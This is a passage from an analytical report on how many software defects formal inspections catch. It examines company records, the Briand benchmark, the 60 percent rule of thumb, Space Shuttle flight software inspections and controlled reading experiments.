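Some published company records roughly agree with Jones's percentages too, though more of them are close to his older averages than to his 2011 ones. Fagan's results also fit the older averages better. IBM's English project caught about 64 percent of its coding errors by inspection, near the older rate of 60 percent and close to the bottom of Jones's 2011 range. The 82 percent at Aetna and the 72 percent in England each took at least two rounds of inspection, yet both are below Jones's 2011 average for a single round. For a typical formal inspection, 55 to 60 percent is therefore a safer assumption than 85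 percent.

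## Published company records and the pooled average of 57 percent

By the mid-1990s several other companies had published catch rates from their own projects. Briand and colleagues collected most of them to build a benchmark, a scale on which a company could compare its inspections with those of others. These are the main records in their collection that come from neither Fagan nor Jones:

| Company or project | Material inspected | Share of defects caught |
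|---|---|---|
| Real-time system of 700,000 lines | Design | 54% |
| Same system | Code | 64% |
| ICL, a British computer maker | Not specified | 57.7% |
| Hewlett-Packard, one division | Mainly code | 60–70% |
| Hewlett-Packard, sales and inventory system | Code | 19% |
| AT&T Bell Laboratories | Code | Over 70% |
| Bull, a computer maker | Code | About 70% |
| IBM Rochester | Source code | 60% |
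| IBM Rochester | Pseudocode (a program outlined in near-English) | 80% |
| IBM Rochester | Module and interface specifications | 88% |
| Cardiac Pacemakers | Life-critical software | 70–90% |

Apart from Hewlett-Packard's 19 percent, every figure is above 50 percent. But the companies stopped counting at different times and didn't all count the same kinds of defects, so the figures are less comparable than they look.

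### What each company counted

The 700,000-line system is the largest project in the table, and more than 400 developers worked on it over several years. Collofello and Woodfield, who published the data in 1989, also give a catch rate of 38 percent for testing. If they estimated the total from defects found later, the other 62 percent must have been found after testing. The record therefore probably includes many defects found in use, which makes its inspection rates more credible than most. If each rate applied to the defects the previous step missed, about 10 percent of the design defects and 22 percent of the coding defects got past all the checks.

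Bull's 70 percent has a weaker basis. *Lessons from three years of inspection data* (Weller, 1993) describes the company's inspection programme for an operating system. The 70 percent comes from a project that replaced inefficient C code for a control microprocessor with Forth code. Bull calculated it at the end of system test, so it leaves out any defects customers found later. If Bull's tests caught only 38 percent of the defects the inspectors missed, as in the 700,000-line system, then for every 70 defects the inspectors found, they would have missed about 79, of which testers found 30. The true catch rate would be 70 out of 149, or 47 percent.

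The figures from Cardiac Pacemakers have the same limitation, since they are shares of the faults detected during development. The same correction would lower the published range from 70–90 percent to 47–77 percent. A pacemaker manufacturer probably tests its software more thoroughly than most companies do, so the real range is likely closer to the published one.

A later example from Bull shows another way to overestimate a catch rate. Weller (1999), in *Defect Management in Development and Test*, wanted to judge inspections before testing, so he predicted the total number of defects from the planned size of the program. He expected the inspections to catch 60 percent, and they seemed to have caught 70 percent. But the finished code was 13 percent larger than planned. If the number of defects grew in proportion, the catch rate was 62 percent. Weller had altered the data in his examples but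 called the examples representative of real projects.

Weller also measured bad fixes. Colleagues inspected every repair made during testing, but 10 percent of the repairs still introduced a new defect. Weller had allowed for 20 percent, and Jones's average is 7 percent.

Hewlett-Packard's rate of 19 percent is from a sales and inventory program written in COBOL and covers only defects that testing could also have found. Most of the other records may include minor defects that no test reveals. Including such defects raised the rate in IBM's English project from 72 to 90 percent. This difference in counting could explain part of the gap between Hewlett-Packard's rate and the others, though probably not all of it.

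The company nevertheless presented that project as a success. Hewlett-Packard's *In This Issue* (1994), the editor's summary in the company's technical journal, gives a return on investment of 787 percent for inspections and 229 percent for testing, but not the share of defects that inspections caught. Each defect took about one hour of work in an inspection and six in testing. At those rates, inspections were worthwhile even if they missed four of every five defects.

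ICL (1986) also published its results in its own journal. Its inspections found 57.7 percent of the defects and took only 6 percent of the development effort.

### How Briand and colleagues arrived at 57 percent

Briand and colleagues wanted to know what share of the cost of finding and fixing defects an inspection saves. For that they needed typical catch rates, and because the published ones varied so much, they used a range with a peak instead of a single number. The means in the last column follow from their other three values:

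| | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design inspection | 25% | 57% | 84% | 55% |
| Code inspection | 19% | 57% | 70% | 49% |

They assumed a triangular distribution, in which the probability rises in a straight line from the minimum to the most likely value and then falls in a straight line to the maximum. Its mean is

(minimum + most likely + maximum) ÷ 3

The 57 percent figure is the peak of each triangular distribution, not the mean. The distribution for code inspections extends further below its peak than above it, which lowers the mean to 49 percent. Only about a quarter of projects would catch more than 57 percent of the defects in their code.

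Briand and colleagues first discarded estimates and data of unclear origin. They took the lowest remaining result as the minimum, the highest as the maximum, and the average of the others as the most likely value. For design, the maximum of 84 percent is the average of IBM Rochester's 80 and 88, and the most likely value is the midpoint between the 54 percent from the 700,000-line system and Jones's industry mean. For code, the minimum is Hewlett-Packard's 19 percent and the maximum is Bull's 70. Their survey of the literature includes Fagan's 82 and 93 percent, but they used neither figure to set the ranges.

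The peak for code is an average of five results. Three come from the table of company records: 60 to 70 percent from Hewlett-Packard, 64 percent from the 700,000-line system, and 60 percent from IBM Rochester. The fourth is from Jones's 1996 article. The fifth is apparently the 38 percent that Glenford Myers measured in an experiment, although the benchmark was meant to describe industrial practice. Without Myers's result, the peak would be about 62 percent.

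Besides the two peaks, Jones supplied the 25 percent minimum for design, which is for informal design reviews, not inspections in Fagan's sense. Without his figures, the peak for design would be 54 percent and would rest on a single project. If Hewlett-Packard's range counts as 65 percent, the average for code implies that Jones's 1996 rate for code inspections was between 55 and 61 percent, far below the 85 percent he gave in 2011.

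ICL's 57.7 percent is not among the inputs, so it does give the benchmark some independent support, although it doesn't separate design from code.

The next step was a simulation. For code inspections followed by testing, the share of costs saved is

catch rate × (1 − cost per defect in inspection ÷ cost per defect in testing)

With the most likely values (a catch rate of 57 percent and efforts of 1.46 and 6 hours), inspections save 43 percent of the effort. Briand and colleagues drew random values from the ranges 2,000 times and got an average saving of 39 percent. The catch rate had the strongest influence on the result, with a correlation of 0.91, compared with less than 0.3 for either effort figure. They concluded that better data on catch rates would improve the benchmark more than anything else.

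### Why the results differ so much

Some of the spread reflects real differences between inspections. Briand and colleagues mention staff experience, the number of participants and sessions, whether the team holds a meeting, the software tools and the kind of program. Some documents are also harder to read than others. The type of document doesn't have a consistent effect. Inspectors at IBM Rochester caught a larger share of the defects in specifications than in code, but those working on the 700,000-line system caught a larger share in code.

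The effectiveness of an inspection also depends on the effort put into it. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988), from Bell Labs, used several hundred code inspections and the results of later testing to relate effectiveness to the hours spent per thousand lines of code. The model was then used to set guidelines for how long inspectors should prepare and how fast they should read.

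Inspections can vary a lot even within one project. Weller plotted the preparation speed of each inspection at Bull and investigated the unusually fast ones. In one, one of the three inspectors hadn't prepared. In another, much of the code was copied and pasted, so the fast reading was harmless. After studying the data, he raised his estimate of the catch rate for new code and lowered it for changes to existing code.

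Other differences come from how the rates are calculated. If a team finds 9 of 10 defects in one document and 10 of 40 in another, it has found 38 percent of the defects overall (19 of 50), but the average of the two rates is 57.5 percent. Briand and colleagues note that some published figures are overall rates for a whole project and others are averages of separate rates.

The order of the checks also affects the figures, because defects that survive one check may be harder to find in the next. A code inspection that follows a design inspection is therefore not directly comparable with one that is the first check on a program.

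### The companies that didn't publish

Companies are more likely to publish good results than bad ones. Briand and colleagues acknowledged this publication bias and added that companies with encouraging results are also the ones likely to have collected enough data to report.

Weller's informal surveys suggest that there were few such companies. From 1994 he asked conference audiences how their organisations handled defects. Nearly all tested their products, and by 1999 most had a system for tracking defects. But only about an eighth also recorded what defects cost and where they originated, and 2 to 3 percent did all of this and used the data to plan their next project. People who attend conference talks on defect data probably work for more careful organisations than average, so the share in the whole industry may have been even smaller.

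To test their benchmark against publication bias, Briand and colleagues lowered the minimum catch rates step by step until they were just above zero. The benchmark sorts projects into five levels, and they wanted at least 75 percent of the simulated projects to stay at the same level. For a single kind of inspection followed by testing, this held as long as the minimum fell by no more than 15 percent of the range, which would take it from 25 to about 16 percent for design and from 19 to about 11 percent for code. They argued that the literature would have to be "quite biased" for the true minimums to be lower still, but left the question open.

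This test doesn't show that 57 percent is a fair figure for the industry, because it adds a few very poor projects at the bottom of the range and apparently leaves the peak where it was. Even with a minimum of zero, the mean for code inspections would be 42 percent. If mediocre results also went unpublished, the peak is too high. For example, if published programmes catch 57 percent of defects on average, and an equal number of unpublished ones catch 30 percent, the overall average is 43.5 percent.

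Nobody knows how many such programmes there were or how well they did. But Hewlett-Packard reported 60 to 70 percent from one division and 19 percent from a project elsewhere in the company, so low rates occurred even where managers took inspections seriously. For a company that has not measured its own inspections, about 50 percent is a better guess for code than the pooled average of 57 percent.

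### The rule that reviews catch 60 percent

A slightly higher figure, 60 percent, has become a rule of thumb for the share of defects that peer reviews catch. Boehm and Basili (2001) state it in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*. They cite "numerous studies" with results from 31 to 93 percent and a median of around 60, but don't name any of them.

The top of that range matches Fagan's 93 percent, which would be 72 percent if unit test were included. The bottom of the range is well above the 19 percent that Hewlett-Packard published seven years earlier. Correcting these two extremes would hardly change the median, so the rule doesn't depend on them.

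The 60 percent figure goes back to a column Boehm wrote in 1987. Of the company records in the table, only ICL's had been published by then. The later records mostly agree with the rule, which is evidence for it, but they are subject to the same publication bias.

The rule's scope is also unclear, because "peer review" can mean much lighter methods than formal inspection. Boehm and Basili list the number of reviews among the things that affect the percentage, so some of the results behind the rule may combine several rounds of review, as Fagan's did. Boehm and Basili also point out that reviewers do worse when many of the defects are easier to find by running the program, such as mistakes in algorithms or in the timing of simultaneous tasks.

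Koopman (2011), in *Peer Reviews and 50/50 Rule*, offers a more modest rule for embedded systems, the software inside machines and devices. Peer review should find about half of the defects and testing the rest. If reviews find less than 40 percent, Koopman concludes that people are skipping them or doing them badly. This threshold is a useful warning sign for managers, but excluding projects that fall below it would inflate any estimate of how well reviews work, because every remaining project would be at 40 percent or higher.

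In a broader survey, *A Literature Survey of the Software Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques*, Wagner (2006) pooled published results for reviews and inspections and found a much lower mean of 34 percent, with a median of 30 and a range from 8.5 to 92.7. Most of these results come from experiments, some with people reading alone. One experiment on reading techniques supplied 16 of the roughly 36 values Wagner lists. Those 16 average about 15 percent, and the other 20 average about 44 percent. The few industrial results, including Hewlett-Packard's 60 to 70 percent, are among the highest.

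Wagner's 34 percent and Boehm and Basili's 60 percent don't contradict each other, because they summarise different mixtures of studies. A formal inspection by a project team is more like the inspections in the company records than like an experiment on individual readers.

### Records of where defects entered

The best company data would record the stage at which each defect entered the product and the stage at which someone removed it. The Personal Software Process, a training method developed at the Software Engineering Institute, teaches programmers to keep such records of their own work. The Team Software Process, which Jones assumed in one of his examples, extends the method to teams.

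*Quality Is Free* analysed data from Personal Software Process classes, in which programmers reviewed their own code using checklists. These reviews could remove 60 percent or more of the defects before unit testing. That is high for people checking their own work; Jones's average for desk-checking is 45 percent. One explanation is that programmers tend to repeat the same mistakes, so a checklist can tell them what to look for. But these were course exercises, so there were no customers to find defects that both the reviews and the tests had missed. Company projects may not match this result, which trained programmers achieved under good conditions.

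More recent industrial data don't necessarily include a catch rate. Vitharana (2017), in *Defect propagation at the project-level*, analysed inspection records from a large software firm and found that the number of defects at one stage was related to the number at the next, from requirements to design to code. Inspectors also found fewer defects per hour as a project moved through these stages. Within each stage, the number found per hour rose with inspection time up to a point and then fell. As with JPL's counts, it is unclear whether there were fewer defects to find or the inspectors missed more.

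Vitharana interprets the link between stages as propagation, in which defects in one document cause defects in the next. A careless team could produce a similar pattern by making many mistakes at every stage. But common propagation would complicate any catch rate based on defects found later. Briand and colleagues assume in their model that each missed defect leads to exactly one later defect. Suppose instead that an inspection finds 6 of 10 defects in a requirements document, and each of the 4 it misses causes 3 defects in the code. A company that counts those 12 coding defects as misses will calculate a catch rate of 6 out of 18, or 33 percent. To get the correct figure of 60 percent, it has to trace the coding defects back to the 4 missed in the requirements.

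## Inspections of the Space Shuttle flight software

IBM's Federal Systems Division, which wrote the primary flight software for the Space Shuttle, kept fault records of a kind most companies lacked. For every fault, its database held the lines of code affected, how long the fault had existed and why nobody had caught it earlier. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) bases its description of the project on a presentation by Ted Keller of IBM. About 275 people supported some 420,000 lines of flight code. Four onboard computers ran identical copies of the program, so one mistake could disable all four. A fifth held a backup program written by another contractor, Rockwell.

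IBM inspected the work at every step. After finding a fault, the team removed it, traced its root cause, corrected the weakness in the process that had let it through, and searched the rest of the program for similar faults. New releases came about once a year. *Defect evolution in a product line environment* (Zelkowitz and Rus, 2004) gives figures for nine of them. Programmers added or changed an average of 45,000 lines per release, or roughly 160 lines a year for each of the 275 people, although they also maintained 1.4 million lines of supporting ground software.

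For *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System* (1984), Spector and Gifford interviewed the IBM managers in charge. One of them, Jack Clemons, said IBM had always inspected designs and code, but less meticulously in the early years. Some of the errors found later were in code from those years. Clemons called rigorous inspections "painful and expensive" but said he would use them from the beginning if he could start again.

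### 80 percent and 98 percent

*An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) reports IBM's own measurements. IBM found about 80 percent of the errors before it assembled the modules of each new release into a complete program, and 98 percent before it first released the program. The checks between those two points therefore found about 90 percent of the remaining errors.

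Both figures cover all of IBM's internal checking, including tests, and the council doesn't break them down by activity, so neither is a catch rate for inspections alone. James Orr, who had tested parts of the software before the first flight, later went through its most dangerous errors one by one in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (2015), but he gives no separate rate for inspections either.

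The 80 percent does allow a rough estimate. Suppose the checks before the build were inspections followed by unit tests, and the unit tests found 30 percent of what the inspectors had missed, which is the most common rate in McConnell's table. The inspections then caught

1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.70) = 0.71

or 71 percent of the errors. That is close to the 72 percent from IBM's English project, which also combines design and code inspections.

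Both of IBM's percentages also depend on when the counting stopped, because errors discovered later would lower them. According to Orr, the software still contained over 300 undiscovered errors in January 1986, which were found over the next 25 years.

Only 12 errors in the Shuttle's primary software had appeared in flight up to 1993, although the Shuttle had already been flying for almost five years by January 1986. Testers and readers found most of the other errors.

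### The errors that got through

NASA ranked errors by the harm they could do, however unlikely that harm was. A severity 1 error could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. Between 1981 and 1993, people reported 16 such errors in released versions of the software. Eight of them were in code that flew, but none took effect in flight. The 12 errors that did take effect in flight were less severe. Three threatened the mission, and the crews and controllers worked around the other nine.

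The council also reports that nine severity 1 errors flew, which agrees with Orr's count. Of the 17 released errors he lists, eight never flew, three flew only in dormant code, and the other six put crews at risk.

Most of the six errors could do harm only in rare circumstances. In one, the program began with the number of working engines set to 0 instead of 3. This mattered only if an engine failed within 40 milliseconds of the boosters igniting, and Orr puts the odds of that at around 1 in 100,000. The error was present on at least 24 missions before a reader at another contractor noticed it in 1988.

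The clean record in flight is partly due to luck, because at least one error that was far more likely to take effect was found only after an attempted launch. In June 1984 NASA tried to launch the Shuttle Discovery with software that could leave too long a gap between two commands to the device that separates the boosters and the fuel tank. Orr puts the chance of that at 1 in 6. The launch stopped six seconds before lift-off, and IBM noticed the possible delay the following month. Engineers at first believed the device would tolerate it, but a test in August showed that it would not, and NASA postponed the next attempt to install a correction.

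### Errors the inspectors should have caught

Some of the 17 errors were ordinary oversights. In 1983 a programmer left out a pair of statements that mark the beginning and end of a block of code. The flow chart in the design showed them, so an inspector comparing it with the code could have noticed the omission. But the block ran to two and a half pages and contained several smaller blocks with the same markers, which made it hard to spot. The error, which flew on 14 missions, meant that if an astronaut typed an invalid number on one display, the program would show an error message and then overwrite data that it needed elsewhere.

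In 1982 IBM inspected the code for a change but released it without testing, apparently because the change was so simple. It turned a fixed limit on acceleration into a value that staff could set for each mission. The limit should have been 0.05 g, but someone entered it in feet per second squared, as 1.61, and the program read that as 1.61 g. The mistake could have left the steering jets without fuel during an emergency fuel dump. A crew found the mistake in a simulator before the software flew.

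The search for root causes could also miss errors. In September 1981, during a simulated emergency landing in Spain, all four primary computers froze. The second and third engine failures had come about a second apart, and the program had re-entered a routine before the first run had finished setting it up. IBM searched the software for other tasks that could go wrong if interrupted halfway, and added questions about such tasks to its inspections. The search missed another severe error of the same kind, found in 1986. Orr thinks an analyst had looked at the right variable but dismissed the danger because the requirements were confusing.

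### Two documents that agree can both be wrong

Even a perfect inspection would have missed some other errors. The National Research Council explains that IBM's inspectors checked whether two descriptions of a module agreed, such as its requirements and its design, but generally not whether the requirements were right for the Shuttle's hardware. Clemons likewise defined "error-free" software as software that conformed completely to its requirements. When the requirements are wrong, every inspector who relies on them can approve the same mistake, so a second inspection would probably miss it too.

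The method was also weak on rare conditions. Inspectors explicitly considered crew mistakes, hardware failures and software faults only when they looked at how loops end and at tasks that take several passes. In a study for NASA of errors in two releases, Herbert Hecht found that rare conditions were the leading cause of problems late in testing. He estimated that handling them better in design and early tests could prevent over half of all failures and over two thirds of the most severe ones.

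Interfaces between contractors' programs were another gap in the inspections. IBM's inspectors checked the names, units and ranges of data passed between modules, but when another company had written one of the programs, they accepted its description of the interface. In 1983 IBM's software sent four guidance values to Rockwell's backup program in the wrong order. The backup would have steered the shuttle incorrectly if the crew had switched to it during launch. The council says that the software flew with this error. Orr says that simulator staff found it before any flight, and his account is probably more reliable because he gives the date and circumstances.

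### The Endeavour rendezvous

In May 1992 the crew of the Shuttle Endeavour tried to reach and repair a stranded Intelsat communications satellite. A program called the Lambert routine was supposed to calculate the engine firings for the approach. It repeated a calculation until the answer settled within set limits, but this time the answer never settled.

The cause was that the computer stored the Shuttle's position and velocity in double precision, which keeps more digits, but stored the limits in single precision. For example, one third is 0.333333 to six digits and 0.333333333333 to twelve. If the shorter number is the upper limit, the longer one exceeds it, although both stand for one third. NASA nearly abandoned the rescue before controllers worked around the problem by sending up a suitable value for the Shuttle's position and velocity from the ground.

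An inspector comparing the code with the requirements would have found nothing wrong, because the requirements specified the precision of each variable. Keller told a magazine that IBM had "properly coded" the software and that it had therefore passed every test before the flight. A fault that causes a malfunction is a defect by the usual definition, but a catch rate that counts only departures from the requirements would exclude this one and so overstate how well the inspections worked.

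A rule against mixing single and double precision might have exposed the fault. IBM's inspection manual had no such rule, whereas Rockwell required its programmers to justify in writing any assignment of a more precise value to a single-precision variable. IBM had used single precision by default because memory was scarce. The memory in the Shuttle's computers had since more than doubled, but apparently nobody had considered switching some variables to double precision.

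NASA had also come close to finding the fault when, after an earlier precision problem, its board in charge of the flight software asked for a search for similar cases. Intermetrics, which checked the software independently of its developers, wrote a tool that found over 3,400 mixed-precision assignments. To save money, NASA limited the detailed analysis to safety-critical functions, which did not include the Lambert routine. The council thought Intermetrics might well have found the error if it had been allowed to continue.

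### What independent checkers added

NASA hired Intermetrics for this work in 1988, after several reviews prompted by the Challenger accident. Intermetrics staff analysed requirements and code and assessed the developers' tests, but rarely ran tests of their own. By 1992 NASA had cut the team from 40 people to 24 and its scope from 15 functions to 6. NASA planned to end the work that October.

The Shuttle programme office agreed that the independent checks had been useful. But it argued that the software and the developers' own checks were now mature enough to do without them, and that the $3.2 million a year might be better spent elsewhere. The National Research Council disagreed in a July 1992 interim report. The independent checkers had written or prompted 37 error reports, including 12 on severity 1 errors that the developers' process had missed. Four of the 12 involved the link between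 the primary and backup software, and one of those four could have shut down all the main engines.

Whether this was good value depends on how likely the errors were to cause an accident. About four years of checking at $3.2 million a year cost roughly $1 million for each severity 1 error, and somewhat more in practice because the team was larger at first. Endeavour had cost about $2 billion. Based on the loss of the vehicle alone, the checks would have paid for themselves if the average error had at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of destroying a Shuttle. Orr's estimates for the errors on his own list range from near certainty to 1 in 100,000, so the financial case is uncertain, but the risk to the crew strengthens the overall case for the checks.

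IBM, Rockwell and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the engine software, each objected that the evidence didn't show that their own part of the process was inadequate. The council replied that it had judged the process as a whole.

Orr's list gives IBM's objection some support. All the errors he dates had been found by the end of April 1988, just before Intermetrics began its checks, and nobody later found another severity 1 error in primary code that had flown. Most of the 12 errors must therefore have been elsewhere, such as in the requirements, in other contractors' programs or in code that IBM had not yet released. The council also expected IBM's inspections to be weak in those areas, so the independent checkers seem to have contributed most in areas the inspectors weren't examining.

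NASA accepted the recommendation and, as the National Research Council reported in 1993, made the independent checks a permanent part of the programme. Zelkowitz and Rus later concluded from the records that the checks were valuable, though NASA's own centre for independent checking partly funded their study.

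## Experiments in which the number of defects was known

An experimenter who starts with a list of all the defects can count the ones inspectors miss. No such list exists for the Shuttle, so nobody knows how many defects its inspectors missed. Glenford Myers ran an experiment with known defects and 59 experienced data-processing professionals, reported in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). His inspection teams found an average of 38 percent of the known defects, well below the rates in most company records.

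Myers's experiment used a 63-statement PL/I program that rearranged text into lines and contained 15 known defects. *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques* (Lott and Rombach, 1996) reports that nine teams of three inspected the program and the other 32 participants tested it. All the participants were on a course for IBM employees. The inspectors prepared alone, for as long as they liked, and then met for up to 90 minutes. They followed no set procedure, so their inspections were less structured than Fagan's.

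The low catch rate was not due to haste. The inspectors needed 75 minutes of working time per defect found, according to results Wagner collected. A team that found 38 percent of the 15 defects, or 5.7, therefore spent about seven hours in total, well over two hours per person. At Fagan's planning rates, inspecting 63 statements takes only half an hour of preparation and a 25-minute meeting.

Inexperience may explain some of these results. About four in ten members of Myers's inspection teams had no experience with inspections, although the teams had more than the testers did. The testers did no better. They mostly tried ordinary inputs and overlooked many wrong results in their output. The most effective approach was to have two people test the program independently and then combine the defects they found.

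The list of 15 defects was also open to dispute. Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reused the program but left out some of the "more controversial" defects, and their version had nine. If the other six were not real defects, the catch rate was at most 5.7 out of 9, or 63 percent, and it was that high only if Myers's teams reported none of the six. Even in an experiment, then, the denominator depends on a judgement about what counts as a defect. Myers's program also had an unusually high density of defects, about one for every four statements, whereas Fagan's sample of error-prone modules had one for every 30 to 70 lines.

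### Which defects readers catch

Basili and Selby ran their experiment three times. The subjects in the first two runs were 42 students at the University of Maryland. The third run, in 1984, used 32 professionals from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center and the contractor Computer Sciences Corporation. They wrote ground software for satellites and had an average of ten years' experience.

Each professional worked alone on three FORTRAN programs of 147 to 365 lines, in separate sessions on different days. The programs had 7, 9 and 12 known defects, and in two of them all the defects were mistakes the original programmers had made. Each professional read one program, tested another from its specification (functional testing), and tested the third with inputs chosen to run every statement (structural testing).

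The readers used stepwise abstraction, a demanding method in which they worked out what each small piece of code did, combined these descriptions until they had one for the whole program, and compared it with the specification. They had only a four-hour tutorial on all three methods. The code had no comments, which Basili and Selby call a worst case for readers.

The professionals nevertheless caught an average of 57 percent of the defects by reading, according to Wagner's list. The two student groups caught 59 and 38 percent. On average, a single professional reading unfamiliar code matched the most likely rate for an inspection team in Briand and colleagues' company benchmark. Individual rates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points among the professionals.

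The catch rate also depended heavily on the type of defect. These averages combine the students and the professionals:

| Type of defect | Example | Reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Wrong arithmetic operator | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Initialisation | Variable starts with the wrong value | 65% | 75% | 46% |
| Interface | Wrong value passed to another module | 47% | 31% | 25% |
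| Control | Wrong condition in an IF statement | 43% | 67% | 49% |
| Data | Wrong position for the last item in a list | 21% | 28% | 27% |
| Cosmetic | Spelling mistake in an error message | 17% | 8% | 8% |

A wrong operator is visible in a single line, which may be why readers caught so many computation defects. A reader has to keep track of how a list is built elsewhere to notice a wrong position in it. But the four programs had only 34 defects in total, fewer than six per type on average and only one of the cosmetic type, so a few unusually hard defects could account for the 21 percent.

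Even so, the table gives a reason not to apply one catch rate to every program. At these rates, readers would catch 68 percent of a program's defects if half were computation defects and half were initialisation defects, but 46 percent if the second half were data defects instead.

Testing would make up for only some of the readers' weaknesses. Functional testers caught two thirds of the control defects, which readers often missed. All three methods did badly on data defects. If reading and functional testing missed defects independently, 57 percent of the data defects would remain after both, compared with 10 percent of the computation defects.

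Readers and functional testers found more of the places where code was missing than structural testers did, probably because both worked closely with the specification. Forty-four percent of the structural testers found no such omissions in a program.

Basili and Selby then asked the professionals what share of the defects they thought they had found. The readers' estimates had a correlation of 0.79 with their actual results, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and none for functional testers. The readers therefore had some idea of how well they had done relative to each other. Their estimates may still have been inaccurate, since the correlation would be just as high if every reader had guessed 20 points too high.

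Years of experience correlated only weakly (0.22) with the number of defects found. The most senior professionals, who averaged 15 years of experience, found a larger share of the defects than the junior ones, but there was no clear difference between the junior and intermediate groups.

Other experiments gave different results on whether reading is better than testing. Lott and Rombach describe one by William Hetzel in 1976, in which 39 students and professionals found fewer defects with a similar reading method than by testing. The choice of program made more difference than the choice of method. Erik Kamsties and Lott repeated Basili and Selby's design with students in 1995 and found no significant difference in the share of failures that people noticed.

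Testers also overlooked many failures that were visible in their own test output. They noticed only about half of them in Hetzel's experiment and about 70 percent in Basili and Selby's.

### Pairs of developers at Bosch Telecom

In *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999) had 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in Germany inspect modules from the company's own running systems during a training course in 1998. On average, pairs of developers caught **58 to 78 percent** of the known defects, depending on the group and the reading method.

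The six modules were written in C and had 375 to 915 lines each. Either the module's author or another very experienced developer planted defects of the kind that testing usually finds, leaving out any that a compiler or checking tool would catch. When participants reported a real defect that wasn't on the list, the researchers added it and rechecked everyone's reports. The final lists had 8 to 16 defects per module and 65 in total, or 18 per thousand lines. This density is within Fagan's range for error-prone modules and far below that of Myers's program.

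The developers read alone, with no time limit. They took about two to three hours on average, reading roughly 190 to 380 lines an hour. This was faster than the 125 lines an hour that Fagan planned for preparation, yet they caught a much larger share of the defects than Myers's teams did. They knew the type of software and the programming language well, and they had a specification that the researchers considered free of defects.

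The researchers scored each pair by combining the defects its two developers had found separately, excluding any found only in the meeting. The exclusion made little difference, because the meetings produced very few new defects. This result doesn't apply to Fagan's kind of meeting, since the Bosch pairs met mainly to discuss what they had already found.

The range of 58 to 78 percent covers two ways of reading. Each developer read one module with a one-page checklist and another with step-by-step instructions for reading as either a tester or a code analyst. The instructions raised the average by about 9 to 15 percentage points.

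A single developer's catch rate must have been lower than the pair's. If two readers are equally good and miss defects independently, then

one reader's catch rate = 1 − √(1 − the pair's catch rate)

This gives 35 to 53 percent for one reader. If both readers tended to miss the same hard defects, the second reader added less, so each must have caught more than this.

In the same study, five pairs read each module with the step-by-step instructions, except for one module that four pairs read. Between them, the pairs found every defect in three of the modules and all but one in each of the other three, for a total of 62 of the 65 planted defects. A typical pair missed about a third of the defects, although few were too hard for a careful reader to find.

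The three defects that all five pairs missed suggest that misses were not independent. If each pair independently had a 30 percent chance of missing any defect, all five would miss about one defect in 400, but they missed one in 22. Three defects are too few for a firm conclusion, but these were probably harder to find than the rest.

### Errors that a million tests had missed

*An Empirical Study on Software Error Detection* (Lim and colleagues, 1995) used accidental errors instead of planted ones, in programs that had been tested unusually heavily. Three teams inspected four versions of the same program, each 573 to 906 lines of Pascal, written by different people for an earlier study. Each version had run on more than 1.1 million random inputs, and on average the versions gave the right answer over 99.99 percent of the time.

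Each of the three teams had only two members. They were graduate students and staff of a South Korean defence agency, and none had used Fagan's method before or knew the programs. Each team inspected all four versions, which had four known errors each, so together the teams had 48 chances to find an error. They succeeded 22 times, a catch rate of **46 percent**. This is lower than at Bosch, as one would expect when the inspectors don't know the programs and the errors have already escaped so many tests.

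Between them, the teams found 14 different errors, about twice as many as the average team found. Myers, Laitenberger and colleagues, and So and colleagues all found a large gain from combining independent searches of the same program.

One of the 14 errors was previously unknown. The program had to calculate the slope of a line through two points, but it divided by the horizontal distance to a third point instead of the second. The mistake was in a branch that ran only when the second and third points had almost the same horizontal position, so the result was nearly always close enough. Three people had read this version in the earlier study without reporting the error. The list of known errors had therefore been incomplete, despite all the testing.

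The teams also reported three errors that did not exist. Such false alarms don't affect the catch rate, but someone has to spend time checking them. Teams that spent longer didn't find significantly more errors, though with only 12 inspections a real effect of time could easily have gone unnoticed.

### What Wagner's survey averages

These results are all higher than the mean of 34 percent in Wagner's survey. Wagner gave every value the same weight because the sample sizes were often unknown, as he explains in the conference version, *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (2006). The result from one of Basili and Selby's groups, which had 13 students, therefore counts as much as Hewlett-Packard's typical rate from industrial inspections.

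The survey's two extremes come from very different kinds of data. The lowest, 8.5 percent, is for people who read with a checklist for less than two hours. The highest, 92.7 percent, appears to be the sum of two figures for the Space Shuttle software, 85.4 percent for inspections before the build and 7.3 percent for other inspections. The 85.4 percent figure alone is higher than the 80 percent that the National Research Council gives for all of IBM's checks before the build, so the two sources probably covered different releases or counted errors differently.

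The 8.5 percent comes from the experiment that supplied 16 values, because Wagner listed its results separately for four kinds of reader and four ranges of reading time. Three other values almost certainly don't belong in the survey. Wagner lists Basili and Selby's results twice, as 59, 38 and 57 percent and as 47, 39 and 36 percent, and labels both sets as code reading.

Given Basili and Selby's own comparisons, the second set must be for structural testing. Among the professionals, functional testers found 11.2 percentage points more of the defects than structural testers, and readers found 16 points more than the average of the two. If structural testers found 36 percent, functional testers found about 47 percent and readers about 58, which fits the 57 percent in the first set.

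Removing those three values and combining the 16 results from one experiment into a single average raises the mean of Wagner's list from 34 to about 43 percent and the median from 30 to about 37 percent. The survey's figures thus depend a good deal on how one divides up the studies.

Even the corrected mean is not the catch rate of a full team inspection, because the list includes results for individual readers and for second inspections of the same material. In one study, the first inspection found 46 percent of the defects and the second found 21 percent. Under Wagner's method, these count as two separate results, which average 33.5 percent. But a team that inspected twice would have found 67 percent if both figures are shares of all the defects, or 57 percent if the second is a share of those that remained.

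Few of the experiments followed Fagan's full procedure either. The survey is more useful for showing how widely results vary than for estimating a typical rate.

### Why company records are higher

Most company records are above 50 percent, partly because some misses never come to light. If an inspection catches a share *c* of the defects, and someone later discovers a share *s* of the missed ones, the company will calculate a rate of

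*c* ÷ (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *s*)

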